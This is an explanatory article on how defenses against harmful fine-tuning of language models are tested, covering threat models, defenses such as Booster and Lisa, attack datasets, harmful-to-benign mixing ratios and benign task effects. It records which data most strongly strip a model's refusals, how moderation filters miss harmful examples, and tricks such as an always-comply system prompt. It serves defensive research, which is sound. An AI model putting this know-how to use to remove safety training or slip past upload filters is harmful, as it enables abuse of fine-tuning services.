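# Attack datasets and harmful-to-benign mixing ratios in tests of harmful fine-tuning defenses

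## Harmful fine-tuning and the mixed-data test

Harmful fine-tuning is additional training that weakens a language model's refusal of harmful requests. A user may do this deliberately, by training the model on examples of harmful answers, or accidentally, when data collected for another purpose contains such examples. Researchers have proposed dozens of defenses since 2023, and they test many of them in the same way. They mix a small share of harmful question-answer pairs into ordinary data, fine-tune a safety-trained model on the mixture, and count how often the model then gives harmful answers.

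A large language model is first trained to predict text, which gives it no particular tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers add that tendency through safety training, also called alignment. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, they collect prompts with the answers they want and adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make each answer more probable given its prompt. If the prompts are harmful questions and the answers are refusals, the model learns to refuse. Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model further based on people's preferences between answers.

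Companies such as OpenAI also sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads a file of examples, the company trains its safety-trained model on them, and the customer uses the result over the internet without access to the weights. Fine-tuning can remove the model's refusals as effectively as it instilled them.

Harmful fine-tuning also takes very little data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service on ten harmful instructions with harmful answers, for less than $0.20. They then gave the model 330 other harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of its answers from 1 to 5. The share graded most harmful rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open model from Meta, ten examples and five weight updates raised the share from 0.3% to 50%. Fifty examples raised it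 to about 80%.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, got a similar result with 100 examples and an hour of training on one graphics processor. They attacked eight open models from five organizations. The models broke the safety rules on 0% to 25.5% of test questions before the attack and on 98% to 99.5% after it, even though the questions covered kinds of harm that were not in the training examples. General ability hardly declined, with Llama-2-13B-Chat's average over six standard benchmarks falling from 55.8 to 55.1.

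Qi and colleagues took the ease of the attack as a sign that safety training changes a model only superficially. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly suggests that safety training relies on small, localized structures in the network and leaves most of it unchanged.

### The threat model

*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual threat model for a fine-tuning service, meaning what the attacker and the defender can each do. The user controls only the uploaded data. Of the *n* examples in the file, a share *p* is harmful. This share is called the harmful ratio, and the harmful count is *k* = *p* × *n*. The rest is benign task data, such as sentences with sentiment labels or math problems with solutions. The harmful ratio can be 0, in which case the file has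 no harmful examples. The provider, as defender, controls the training algorithm and its settings, and may filter or alter the file. It also keeps two datasets: harmful questions with safe answers, for safety training, and the defender's harmful set, which pairs harmful questions with harmful answers and is used to build a defense.

The user may be malicious or careless. A malicious user might want to get the provider into legal trouble, since the harmful answers would come from the provider's servers. Huang and colleagues think carelessness is more common.

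Another somewhat doubtful assumption, made in *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a defense of that name, and in other papers on defenses, is that harmful examples cannot easily be told apart from benign ones. OpenAI and Google now screen uploaded data, according to the survey by Huang and colleagues, but how much that helps depends on the filter. When Qi and colleagues ran 100 harmful instructions through OpenAI's moderation tool, it flagged 17, whereas their GPT-4 grader gave all 100 examples the worst grade. The moderation model measured in the survey missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. In a file of 100 harmful and 900 benign examples, that filter would leave about 8 harmful ones and remove about 33 benign ones. Eight is close to the ten that were enough against GPT-3.5 Turbo, though here they would be diluted in more than 860 benign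 examples. The standard test includes no filter, so it measures what happens once harmful data have already got through.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder to defend. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) assume that the defender can do nothing once the attacker has the weights. The attacker then chooses the data, the algorithm and every setting. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) limit only the attacker's computing budget, to roughly 500 training steps.

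### Where a defense can act

Because the provider runs the whole process, it can step in at several points. An alignment-stage defense changes the safety training, before any user's data arrive. A fine-tuning-stage defense filters the user's data or changes how the model trains on them. A post-fine-tuning defense repairs the model afterwards, for instance by finding the weights most responsible for harmful answers and setting them to zero. (The survey has lately added an earlier stage, the cleaning of the text on which the model first trains.)

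The provider runs an alignment-stage defense once, however many customers later fine-tune the model, but has to run defenses at the other two stages for every fine-tuning request.

Five defenses recur throughout this literature, the first four at the alignment stage:

- **Vaccine.** Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, disturb the model's internal representations during safety training, in the direction that does most damage, so that the model learns to give safe answers in spite of the disturbance.
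- **RepNoise.** Rosati and colleagues push the model's internal representations of harmful text towards random noise, so that later training has less to recover.
- **TAR.** Tamirisa and colleagues simulate fine-tuning attacks during training and adjust the weights so that the safeguard survives them.
- **Booster.** Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate one step of training on harmful data and penalize the model for how much better that step makes it at producing harmful answers.
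- **Lisa.** This fine-tuning-stage defense from Huang and colleagues alternates between safety examples and the user's data, with a penalty on how far the weights drift at each turn.

RepNoise, TAR and Booster all need a defender's harmful set. Vaccine and Lisa make do with harmful questions and safe answers.

### The test, step by step

The Booster paper uses a typical setup. Huang and colleagues start with the version of Llama2-7B that has no safety training and align it themselves, using 5,000 harmful questions with safe answers. They set aside another 5,000 harmful question-answer pairs for the defenses that need them. Both sets come from BeaverTails, a large public collection of questions with safe and unsafe answers.

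The next step is to build the user's file, which by default has *n* = 1,000 examples, a fraction *p* = 0.1 of them harmful. That makes 100 unsafe BeaverTails pairs and 900 examples from SST2, a sentiment-labeling task. The 100 pairs come from the same distribution as the defender's harmful set but don't overlap with it. The model trains on the file for 20 passes using LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

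The researchers then give the fine-tuned model 1,000 unseen BeaverTails instructions, and a moderation model classifies each answer. The harmful score is the percentage of answers it flags as harmful, so a lower score is safer. The researchers also test the fine-tuned model on 872 SST2 examples. The fine-tune accuracy is the percentage it labels correctly.

Finally they repeat everything without a defense. This undefended baseline gets ordinary safety training and ordinary fine-tuning on the same file.

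| Method | Harmful score (%) | Fine-tune accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended baseline | 33.70 | 93.12 |
| RepNoise | 32.10 | 93.00 |
| Vaccine | 28.30 | 93.69 |
| Lisa | 23.70 | 92.32 |
| Booster | 8.30 | 93.23 |

Booster cuts the harmful score by about three quarters without reducing accuracy, while RepNoise barely differs from no defense. These figures come from the team that developed Booster, which also chose the test setup. The starting model matters too. It learned to refuse from 5,000 examples, whereas Meta's own chat version was trained on about 100,000 safety examples, according to Yang and colleagues. The survey reports that many other groups start from that chat version.

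A defense has to be judged on both harmful score and task accuracy, because it can keep the harmful score down simply by preventing the model from learning anything. In the Vaccine paper, Huang and colleagues tested EWC, an older method for preventing forgetting, on grade-school math problems mixed with harmful examples. EWC lowered the harmful score from 68.4 to 51.4, but it also lowered the share of math problems solved from 23.4% to 5.8%. Good accuracy doesn't show that a model is safe, either. In the Lisa paper, Huang and colleagues found that 5% harmful data raised the harmful score by more than 15 points but barely changed accuracy, so a provider who measured only performance on the customer's task would not notice the increase.

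The baseline matters because harmful scores from different papers are not directly comparable. With the same base model, task, *p* and *n*, the undefended model scored 55.2 in the Vaccine paper and 33.7 in the Booster paper. The papers differ in their safety data, training settings and test prompts. Vaccine scored 48.2 in its own paper, which beats the baseline there but would look worse than no defense in the table above. Readers can instead compare the gap between a defense and the baseline reported with it.

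Some papers instead report an attack success rate, the percentage of harmful prompts that the model answers rather than refuses, by each test's own criterion. This is similar to the harmful score but not identical. In an example printed in the Vaccine paper, someone asks for the scariest way to discipline a dog, and the defended model recommends praise and treats. The moderation model marks this answer as harmless, but a test that counted everything except a refusal would record a successful attack.

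### Where the protocol came from

In their 2023 attacks, Qi and colleagues and Yang and colleagues trained on harmful examples alone to show how few an attack needs, although Qi and colleagues also reported damage from purely benign data and from ten examples that gave the model an obedient persona. Defense papers introduced mixtures because a provider has to protect a customer's real task as well as the model's refusals. The Vaccine paper, from February 2024, cites Qi and colleagues for its threat model and adds the parameters *p* and *n*, with BeaverTails as the harmful source and four benign tasks to mix it into. The Lisa paper used the same setup in May. Both papers come from a group at the Georgia Institute of Technology that also produced Booster and the survey, so the people who did most to shape the test have also used it to evaluate several of their own defenses.

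Others have since adopted this test setup. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) use the same threat model, four benign tasks and two metrics to test *Antibody*, a defense that acts during both safety training and fine-tuning. They also keep a harmful dataset derived from BeaverTails. Their default fine-tuning file has 1,000 examples, of which 200 are harmful (*p* = 0.2) and 800 are math problems, and they test with 699 harmful prompts. The default model is still Llama-2-7B, from 2023.

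With a shared protocol, researchers can compare a new defense with older ones under equal conditions, but the results are also tied to one kind of data. In the Booster test, the defender's harmful set, the harmful examples in the user's file and the test prompts all come from BeaverTails. Rosati and colleagues list generalization among their conditions for a successful defense, but they define it as resistance to unseen examples from the same harmful dataset, and they claim only this kind of generalization for RepNoise. A real customer's file may contain harmful material from a different source, or none that any filter would recognize, so a good score on one mixture may not predict how a defense performs on other data.

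## Choosing the harmful examples

An attack that uses a hundred harmful examples can be strong or weak, depending on the dataset they come from. The most common source is BeaverTails, which supplied the harmful data for 16 of the 38 defenses that Huang and colleagues list in their survey. The others were tested with data from more than a dozen sources, a few of which, such as a set of grade-school math problems, contain nothing harmful.

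An attack needs harmful answers as well as harmful questions, because fine-tuning works by making given answers more probable. Testing requires only questions, because the fine-tuned model writes the answers itself.

### Datasets with harmful answers

BeaverTails contains 333,963 question-answer pairs. It started from prompts that the AI company Anthropic had gathered by red-teaming, in which people try to draw harmful answers from a model. Alpaca-7B, a small model with no safety training, generated the answers, and crowdworkers labeled each pair safe or unsafe. The unsafe pairs fall into 14 categories of harm, including animal abuse, hate speech and violent crime.

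RepNoise needs both a harmful answer and a refusal for the same question, so Rosati and colleagues made their own version of BeaverTails. They kept only unsafe questions with unsafe answers, had Llama-2-7b-chat answer the same questions, and used a classifier to check that the new answers were safe. This left 18,106 questions with both kinds of answer. Their attack data came from the same set, which Huang and colleagues have since used for safety training. Papers tend to call both this version and the original BeaverTails, so readers have to check which one a test used.

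Qi and colleagues used at most 100 harmful examples in their attacks, a set that later papers named PureBad. They took conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming data, cut each one down to a single harmful instruction and answer, and checked by hand that all of them were harmful. They also began each example with a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) that told the model to always execute users' instructions.

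HH-RLHF, also from Anthropic, is a human preference dataset with two answers to each prompt. Tamirisa and colleagues used it for attacks on TAR. The harmful part of PKU-SafeRLHF, another preference dataset, supplied the training data for Jailbreak-tune, a 2025 attack that adds jailbreak phrases to harmful questions. These phrases are meant to keep a model from refusing. LAT-Harmful, from 2024, pairs harmful requests with answers that comply.

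AdvBench, from 2023, pairs harmful instructions with target answers. Some early attacks used it as training data, but other researchers use only its instructions, as test prompts.

The toxicity split of DecodingTrust, a benchmark of model trustworthiness, instead uses prompts that instruct the model to continue a piece of toxic text. Rosati and colleagues kept only the examples with toxic continuations and had Llama-2-7b-chat write a harmless alternative for each, which gave them 351 pairs. A model trained on these learns to produce abusive language, whereas BeaverTails also covers harmful advice in polite language.

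| Dataset | Form | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Question with a safe or unsafe answer | Attacks on Vaccine, Booster and Lisa |
| BeaverTails with refusals | Harmful question with a harmful answer and a refusal | Attacks on RepNoise; safety training |
| PureBad | Harmful instruction with a harmful answer | Attacks with 10 to 100 examples |
| HH-RLHF | Prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer | Attacks on TAR |
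| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmful question with a harmful answer (harmful part) | The Jailbreak-tune attack |
| LAT-Harmful | Harmful request with a compliant answer | Attacks on GradShield |
| DecodingTrust toxicity split | Toxic text with a toxic continuation | Attacks on RepNoise |
| AdvBench | Harmful instruction with a target answer | Early attacks; now also testing |
| HEx-PHI | Harmful instruction only | Testing |
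| DirectHarm4 | Harmful prompt only | Testing |
| GSM-Danger | Harmful prompt only | Testing |

These datasets are less independent than they appear. BeaverTails and PureBad both draw on Anthropic's red-teaming data, as do the attack sets used to test several other defenses. Replacing BeaverTails with PureBad gives a researcher different answers and more careful checking, but the questions still come from the same original collection.

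### HEx-PHI is not PureBad

Qi and colleagues produced two datasets for one paper, and later work often confuses them. They trained on PureBad and tested on 330 harmful instructions without answers, now known as HEx-PHI. They drew 11 categories, such as malware, fraud and political campaigning, from the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and collected 30 instructions for each. They made sure the two datasets didn't overlap.

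The survey by Huang and colleagues contains an example of this confusion. One table lists HEx-PHI as the harmful dataset for Qi and colleagues' attack, while another correctly describes HEx-PHI as prompts only. The survey also lists HEx-PHI for Constrain-SFT, a fine-tuning-stage defense, but then quotes that defense's paper, which describes training on 100 harmful inputs with harmful answers. That description sounds like PureBad. The same problem occurs with GSM-Danger, which the survey lists as the harmful dataset for PTST, a defense whose developers fine-tuned on ordinary math problems.

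When a paper reports an attack "with HEx-PHI", the model was probably trained on PureBad and tested on HEx-PHI. But it may instead have been trained on HEx-PHI questions with newly written answers. Rosati and colleagues did this in one experiment. A Llama-2-7b-chat model whose safety training they had already broken wrote the harmful answers, the original model wrote the refusals, and the researchers checked both by hand. Anyone who trains on such a set has to test on other questions, since the model has already seen these. A paper should therefore report where the harmful answers came from, so that readers can tell whether the test prompts were new to the model.

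### What makes harmful data strong

The best evidence that the dataset matters comes from Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *GradShield*, a paper on a defense that removes examples likely to make the model refuse less. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice with the same training settings, each time on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, a harmful ratio of about 9%. The harmful examples came from LAT-Harmful in one run and Anthropic's red-teaming data in the other. They then gave each model 100 AdvBench questions and counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

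Before fine-tuning, 4% of the attacks succeeded. The red-teaming data raised this to 16%, and LAT-Harmful raised it to 98%. GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the average was 1.31 with the red-teaming data and 4.96 with LAT-Harmful. The two fine-tuned models summarized dialogues equally well. LAT-Harmful was about as strong with four other benign tasks and with three other models, where success rates ranged from 96% to 99%.

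The defenses also ranked differently on the two datasets:

| Defense | Attack success with LAT-Harmful (%) | Attack success with red-teaming data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 16 |
| SafeInstr | 93 | 0 |
| BackdoorAlign | 84 | 2 |
| OpenAI moderation | 75 | 21 |
| Llama Guard | 7 | 11 |
| GradShield | 1 | 6 |

SafeInstr, which here adds 100 examples of safe behavior to the user's file, looks perfect against the red-teaming data and nearly useless against LAT-Harmful. Llama Guard, a model that screens each example for harmful content, was much more useful against LAT-Harmful, presumably because explicit harm is easier to spot. Gaps of a few points in the right-hand column mean little, since 100 test questions give a sampling error of about four points at a 16% success rate. Sampling error may be why OpenAI's filter seems to have made things slightly worse.

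Hu and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to the content of LAT-Harmful, which pairs direct requests for particularly harmful material with answers. This explanation is plausible, but it combines several properties that other experiments can partly separate.

Explicitly harmful content is a poor guide to an attack's strength. OpenAI's moderation tool missed most of the harmful instructions in Qi and colleagues' 100-example attack and flagged only 21 of the answers. Google's Perspective API flagged 17 answers and Detoxify flagged 27. Yet fine-tuning on these examples raised the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers rated most harmful to 91.8%. Identity-shifting data, which has no explicitly harmful content, can also do a lot of damage. The examples seem to need to show a model complying with the request, however mild the wording.

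There is little evidence on how the length and detail of harmful answers affect an attack. Huang and colleagues cite work showing that the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of an answer largely determine whether the rest is safe. If so, even short answers could teach a model to stop refusing. More detailed answers might have more effect on what the model says once it stops refusing, and on whether a grader considers that harmful. The exact opening seems to matter little. Hu and colleagues noticed that their attacked models began most answers with "Sure", so they rewrote every harmful training answer to begin with an offer of help that starts with "I", as many refusals do. The attack then succeeded on all 100 questions.

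Some examples in a harmful dataset may be mislabeled. If 10 of 100 examples are harmless and irrelevant, 90 harmful ones remain, which probably changes little. Refusals mislabeled as harmful answers are a bigger problem, because they train the model to refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues measured something close to this when they tried adding safety examples as a defense. Adding 10 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones reduced the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers graded most harmful from 91.8% to 72.1%, and adding 50 reduced it to 26.4%.

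Preference datasets call for particular caution because a rejected answer is one that a rater liked less than the alternative, and it may still be a refusal or a harmless reply. BeaverTails labels safety directly, but the labels come from crowdworkers. Rosati and colleagues trained a classifier on about 330,000 of its pairs, and the classifier agreed with the human labels with an F1 score of 0.87 out of 1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Classifier errors surely explain some of the disagreement, but inconsistent labels may also contribute.

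**Breadth.** An attack dataset doesn't have to cover many kinds of harm to be effective. Rosati and colleagues attacked the undefended Llama-2-7b-chat with 1,000 BeaverTails pairs from one area at a time: crime, privacy, toxic language, violence or sexual content. At the lowest of three learning rates (the size of each weight update), a classifier scored the resulting models' average harmfulness between 0.40 and 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 after an attack with 1,000 pairs from the whole dataset. At the middle learning rate, the narrow attacks scored 0.75 to 0.81 and the broad one 0.73. This fits an earlier finding by Yang and colleagues that the damage spreads to kinds of harm missing from the training examples.

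**Similarity to the test prompts.** A model can also score as harmful because it has learned to imitate the attack data. Rosati and colleagues showed this with a control experiment on a network with random weights, which had no language ability or safety training to lose. After training on 10,000 BeaverTails pairs at the lowest learning rate, it scored 0.86, compared with 0.74 for Llama-2-7b-chat after the same training. It had picked up the style of the harmful answers, but its output would probably not have helped anyone commit a crime.

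In this experiment, as in the Booster test, the attack data, test questions and classifier all came from BeaverTails. Test prompts from elsewhere, such as HEx-PHI or AdvBench, make it harder to get a high score by imitation, but the grader then has to suit the new prompts. On the same answers from a badly damaged model, Rosati and colleagues got average scores of 0.73 from their own classifier, 0.18 from the Perspective API and 0.01 from OpenAI's moderation tool. Perspective was originally built to moderate online comments, so it scores abusive wording higher than polite instructions for a crime.

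### Why 100 examples barely changed one model

Rosati and colleagues also tried to reproduce the 100-example attack of Qi and colleagues on Llama-2-7b-chat. After the original attack, 80% of the model's answers got the worst possible grade. In the reproduction, the average harmfulness score rose from 0.04 to 0.06. Rosati and colleagues say they used the same settings, but they took 100 harmful examples from BeaverTails because Qi and colleagues had not released theirs. Rosati and colleagues suggest the difference in data as a possible reason for the different results. The training settings and the classifier are also possible reasons.

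The classifier is the least likely of these explanations. Rosati and colleagues checked it against GPT-4o-mini, using Qi and colleagues' grading instructions. The unattacked model scored 0.05 with the classifier and 1.23 out of 5 with GPT-4o-mini. After a successful attack, it scored 0.73 and 4.27. A model that the classifier scored at 0.06 would therefore probably get a grade not far above 1.2, whereas the original attack produced an average of 4.54. The test questions also differed, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

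The training settings deserve more suspicion, because the result of an attack depends heavily on them. Qi and colleagues trained on their 100 examples five times in batches of 10, for a total of 50 weight updates. Rosati and colleagues' weakest standard attack used 1,000 examples in batches of 8, or 125 updates, at a somewhat lower learning rate, and brought the score only to 0.47. But 50 updates can be enough. In the experiment with newly answered HEx-PHI questions, 100 examples and about 50 updates brought even a model protected by RepNoise to 0.74.

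Rosati and colleagues also repeated Qi and colleagues' identity-shifting attack, this time with ten examples of the original kind. The average grade rose from 1.02 to 4.2, close to the 4.15 in the original paper, so their training setup could evidently reproduce a published attack on this model.

This leaves the data as the best explanation, although a missing system prompt may also have contributed. Qi and colleagues trained and tested with a system prompt that told the model always to execute instructions. If the BeaverTails examples had no such prompt, the reproduction lacked part of the attack. The identity-shifting examples include their own system prompt, so their success doesn't rule out a missing prompt as a cause.

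The original source of the data doesn't explain much either. PureBad comes from Anthropic's red-teaming data, which was the weak dataset in Hu and colleagues' comparison. The difference may come from the hand-checking, the system prompt, or Qi and colleagues' use of harmful examples alone. To find out, someone could train Llama-2-7b-chat on PureBad and on 100 BeaverTails pairs, each with and without the system prompt, and have both graders score all four models.

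Training on 100 BeaverTails examples can still do damage. In the Booster test, the undefended model gave harmful answers to a third of the prompts after training on that many. But it had much lighter safety training than Meta's chat model and a long fine-tuning run. With Meta's model and a shorter run, the same 100 examples might do almost no damage for a defense to prevent.

### Most defenses have a test of their own

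These differences matter more because defenses are often tested on different data. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) looked at 24 defenses from the preceding year in *SafeTuneBed*, which presents a toolkit for testing defenses under common conditions. More than 60% of them, so at least 15, had a combination of test datasets that no other defense shared. The count appears to include benign datasets, so some of these defenses may have used the same harmful data. Conversely, two defenses can list the same dataset but use different data, as with the two versions of BeaverTails.

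When scores come from different papers, the usual remedy is to compare each defense with its own undefended baseline. This only partly corrects for differences in the harmful examples, and it can't predict how a defense would do on another paper's data. For example, SafeInstr removed all 16 points of attack success with the red-teaming data but only 5 of 98 points with LAT-Harmful. Huang and colleagues decline to say which defenses work best against which attacks, partly because the datasets vary so much even among attacks of the same type.

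A researcher with a new defense can avoid the problem by rerunning the older defenses on the new data, as Hu and colleagues did. This takes computing time and requires working code for each defense. Readers may also wonder how hard the researcher tried to find good settings for the older defenses.

### Matching the data to the claim

BeaverTails is the sensible default for testing a claim that a new defense beats older ones, because many older defenses already have results on it. It's also large enough to provide separate examples for the defender, the attacker and the test at almost any harmful ratio. Hossain and colleagues chose it as their main harmful dataset because they could control the ratio, which they raise to as much as 30%. The version by Rosati and colleagues is the better choice for a defense that needs refusals to the same questions.

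A claim that a defense withstands strong attacks should be tested on stronger data. LAT-Harmful is the obvious candidate because it thoroughly broke every undefended model that Hu and colleagues tried it on. Unlike a weak dataset, it can also show whether the defense still works when the user's examples push the model strongly toward harmful behavior. Anthropic's unfiltered red-teaming data better represents a careless customer whose file contains some unpleasant conversations, so a good result on it is little evidence that the defense would stop a determined attacker.

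PureBad suits claims about attacks with very few examples, and its hand-checked labels reduce doubt about whether the examples are harmful. It has at most 100 examples, so it can make up no more than a tenth of a 1,000-example file. If the attack uses all of them, none are left for the defender. HH-RLHF suits comparisons with TAR, or a provider who fine-tunes on preferences, since it has two answers to each prompt. Anyone who uses its rejected answers as attack data should first read a sample of them.

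The DecodingTrust split can show whether a defense covers toxic language as well as harmful advice. With 351 examples, it is too small for large attacks, and it needs a toxicity grader such as the Perspective API. Llama-2-7b-chat also starts out worse on this split, scoring 0.24 for toxicity before any attack, compared with 0.05 for harmfulness on BeaverTails questions.

AdvBench works best as a test set, along with HEx-PHI and DirectHarm4, provided its instructions are not in the training data. HEx-PHI has the advantage that its categories follow what companies prohibit.

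The starting model has to refuse the requests in the dataset, because otherwise the attack has no refusals to remove. Rosati and colleagues considered testing RepNoise on malicious code but decided against it because their starting models already wrote such code. The undefended baseline is therefore worth running first. If its harmful score is already high before fine-tuning, or hardly rises afterward, the dataset can't be used to tell whether a defense works.

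## Choosing the benign task data

Benign task data make up about nine-tenths of the user's file in a typical test, and researchers use them to check whether a defense still lets the model learn. The choice of benign data also affects how harmful the model becomes, even when the share of harmful examples stays the same, and can change which defense looks best.

### The usual tasks

Most tests draw on the same few datasets. The examples in this table are invented.

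| Dataset | Invented example | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 (sentiment) | "The plot drags, but the two leads are a delight." Answer: positive | The label matches |
| AGNEWS (news topics) | "Rovers win the cup with a late penalty." Answer: sports | The label matches |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | "Ana buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 8. How many are left?" Answer: 3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 8 = 28 | The final number is right |
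| AlpacaEval (open questions) | "How do I keep basil alive indoors?" Answer: a few paragraphs of advice | A GPT model judges the answer helpful |
| Alpaca (open instructions) | "Write a short thank-you note to a neighbor." Answer: the note | GPT-4 judges the answer helpful |
| Dialogue summaries | A chat in which Tom asks Mia to bring the cake on Friday and she agrees. Answer: Mia will bring the cake on Friday | The words overlap with a human summary |

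In the Booster test, every SST2 example starts with the same instruction, which asks for the sentiment of a sentence and allows only "positive" or "negative" as an answer. For AlpacaEval, Huang and colleagues train the model on answers written by GPT-4 and then have ChatGPT rate the fine-tuned model's answers to new questions.

The usual score for summaries, Rouge-1 F1, measures how many single words a model's summary shares with a human one. If the human summary is "Mia will bring the cake on Friday" and the model writes "Mia will bring cake Friday", all five of the model's words are in the human summary (precision 5/5), and they cover five of its seven words (recall 5/7). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.83. "Mia won't bring the cake on Friday" would score 0.86, so a high Rouge score doesn't guarantee a correct summary.

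Some of these tasks reveal much more than others about how much a defense harms performance on the customer's task. SST2 is so easy that all five methods in the Booster test scored between 92% and 94%. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (Ham, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested several older defenses on Llama3-8B. Vaccine lowered accuracy on SST2 from 93.3% to 89.4%, which a provider might accept, but it lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 41.2% to 23.2%.

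GSM8K is only useful for this purpose if the model can do some math. Llama2-7B solves about 15% of the problems after fine-tuning without a defense, which leaves little accuracy to lose. AlpacaEval scores are based on few questions, 122 in Huang and colleagues' tests and 105 in Nguyen and colleagues'. Nguyen and colleagues also ran it only once, to save on fees for the GPT judge, but averaged the other tasks over three runs. Differences of a few points in helpfulness could easily be chance.

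### The same harmful share, different harm

The Booster paper compares five methods on four benign tasks, with Llama2-7B as the model and a harmful ratio of 10%. These are the harmful scores:

| Method | SST2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K (main results) | GSM8K (appendix) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended baseline | 33.7 | 30.7 | 14.8 | 23.2 | 40.7 |
| RepNoise | 32.1 | 27.3 | 16.6 | 23.8 | 36.5 |
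| Vaccine | 28.3 | 25.2 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 43.4 |
| Lisa | 23.7 | 16.8 | 5.1 | 10.0 | 14.3 |
| Booster | 8.3 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 9.5 | 36.7 |

GSM8K has two columns because the main results probably contain a mistake. The paper's appendix reports GSM8K results at several harmful ratios. At 5%, the harmful scores and accuracies for the undefended model and RepNoise are identical to those in the main results, so Huang and colleagues seem to have used 5% harmful data for the GSM8K column and 10% for the others. The appendix column gives the scores at 10%.

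This affects how the defenses rank. In the main results, Vaccine beats Booster on GSM8K by 3.7 to 6.4 but loses badly on SST2. At 10% harmful data, Booster is only slightly ahead. The gap between tasks also shrinks but doesn't disappear. With the same share of harmful examples, the undefended model still gives harmful answers to 23% of test prompts after training on math and 34% after training on sentiment labels.

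Nguyen and colleagues also ran the same four tasks, using Llama2-7B with 20% harmful data, as did Ham and colleagues, using Llama3-8B with 10%. The next table gives the harmful scores of the undefended models, with the appendix figure for GSM8K in the first column.

| Benign task | Llama2-7B, 10% harmful | Llama2-7B, 20% harmful | Llama3-8B, 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 33.7 | 36.3 | 41.7 |
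| AGNEWS | 30.7 | 34.6 | 26.8 |
| GSM8K | 23.2 | 23.9 | 19.5 |
| AlpacaEval | 40.7 | 39.5 | 23.7 |

GSM8K gives the lowest score in all three columns. AlpacaEval gives the highest on Llama2-7B but comes close to the bottom on Llama3-8B, so the tasks have no fixed order from mild to severe. The one exception to the GSM8K result is with Qwen2-7B, where Huang and colleagues got 37.9 on GSM8K and only 25.5 on SST2. However, Ham and colleagues got 11.3 for the same model on GSM8K at the same harmful ratio, and Nguyen and colleagues got 14.5 at twice that ratio, so the 37.9 looks like an outlier.

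The benign task may matter less when the harmful data are as strong as LAT-Harmful, which worked about equally well with all five tasks Hu and colleagues tried.

### Booster and Lisa change places

On SST2, Booster clearly beats Lisa. On AlpacaEval the order reverses, and it does so in the results of all three groups:

| Test | Undefended | Booster | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, Llama2-7B, 10% harmful | 33.7 | 8.3 | 23.7 |
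| SST2, Llama2-7B, 20% harmful | 36.3 | 14.3 | 22.9 |
| SST2, Llama3-8B, 10% harmful | 41.7 | 9.3 | 18.3 |
| AlpacaEval, Llama2-7B, 10% harmful | 40.7 | 36.7 | 14.3 |
| AlpacaEval, Llama2-7B, 20% harmful | 39.5 | 36.9 | 11.4 |
| AlpacaEval, Llama3-8B, 10% harmful | 23.7 | 29.4 | 10.1 |

On AlpacaEval, Booster barely helps with Llama2-7B and does worse than no defense with Llama3-8B. Vaccine does worse than no defense on AlpacaEval in all three papers. At least under these training settings, a provider who chose between Booster and Lisa based on SST2 results would pick the wrong one for a customer whose task is answering open-ended questions.

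Reported averages across tasks can hide this. In the Booster paper, Booster and Lisa have almost the same average harmful score over the four tasks (14.6 and 15.0), although they differ by more than 15 points on SST2 and more than 22 on AlpacaEval.

### Why the task matters

The AlpacaEval runs are much longer than the others. For the other three tasks, Huang and colleagues train on 1,000 examples for 20 passes, which is 2,000 weight updates at 10 examples per batch. AlpacaEval has too little training data for that, so they use 700 examples and 100 passes, or 7,000 updates. The AlpacaEval training set has fewer harmful examples (70 instead of 100), but the model sees each of them 100 times instead of 20.

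This could explain much of Booster's poor performance. Nguyen and colleagues kept the task fixed at GSM8K and found that Booster's harmful score rose sharply as they increased the number of passes from 10 to 100. They point out that a defense built in before fine-tuning is static and may not withstand a large number of steps. Lisa, by contrast, returns to safety examples throughout fine-tuning, so a longer run also includes more safety training.

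Training length is probably not the whole explanation, though. Antibody stayed below 10 on GSM8K even after 100 passes, but scored 24.2 on AlpacaEval after the same number. Open questions seem to make defense harder, although the AlpacaEval figure comes from a single run.

**Answer length.** The harmful ratio is measured in examples, but a language model learns from tokens. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, define the loss on an example as a sum over the tokens of its answer, so a long answer counts for more than a short one unless the training code corrects for length.

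Suppose a harmful answer has 80 tokens, an SST2 sentiment label has 1, and a GSM8K math solution has 120. These lengths are illustrative, not measured. If 100 of 1,000 training examples are harmful, they contain 8,000 answer tokens. When the other 900 examples come from SST2, they add 900 tokens, so harmful text makes up about 90% of the answer tokens the model trains on. When they come from GSM8K, they add 108,000 tokens, and the harmful share falls to about 7%.

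In general, if harmful answers average *L*ₕ tokens and benign ones *L*ᵦ, the harmful share of answer tokens is

*pL*ₕ / (*pL*ₕ + (1 − *p*)*L*ᵦ).

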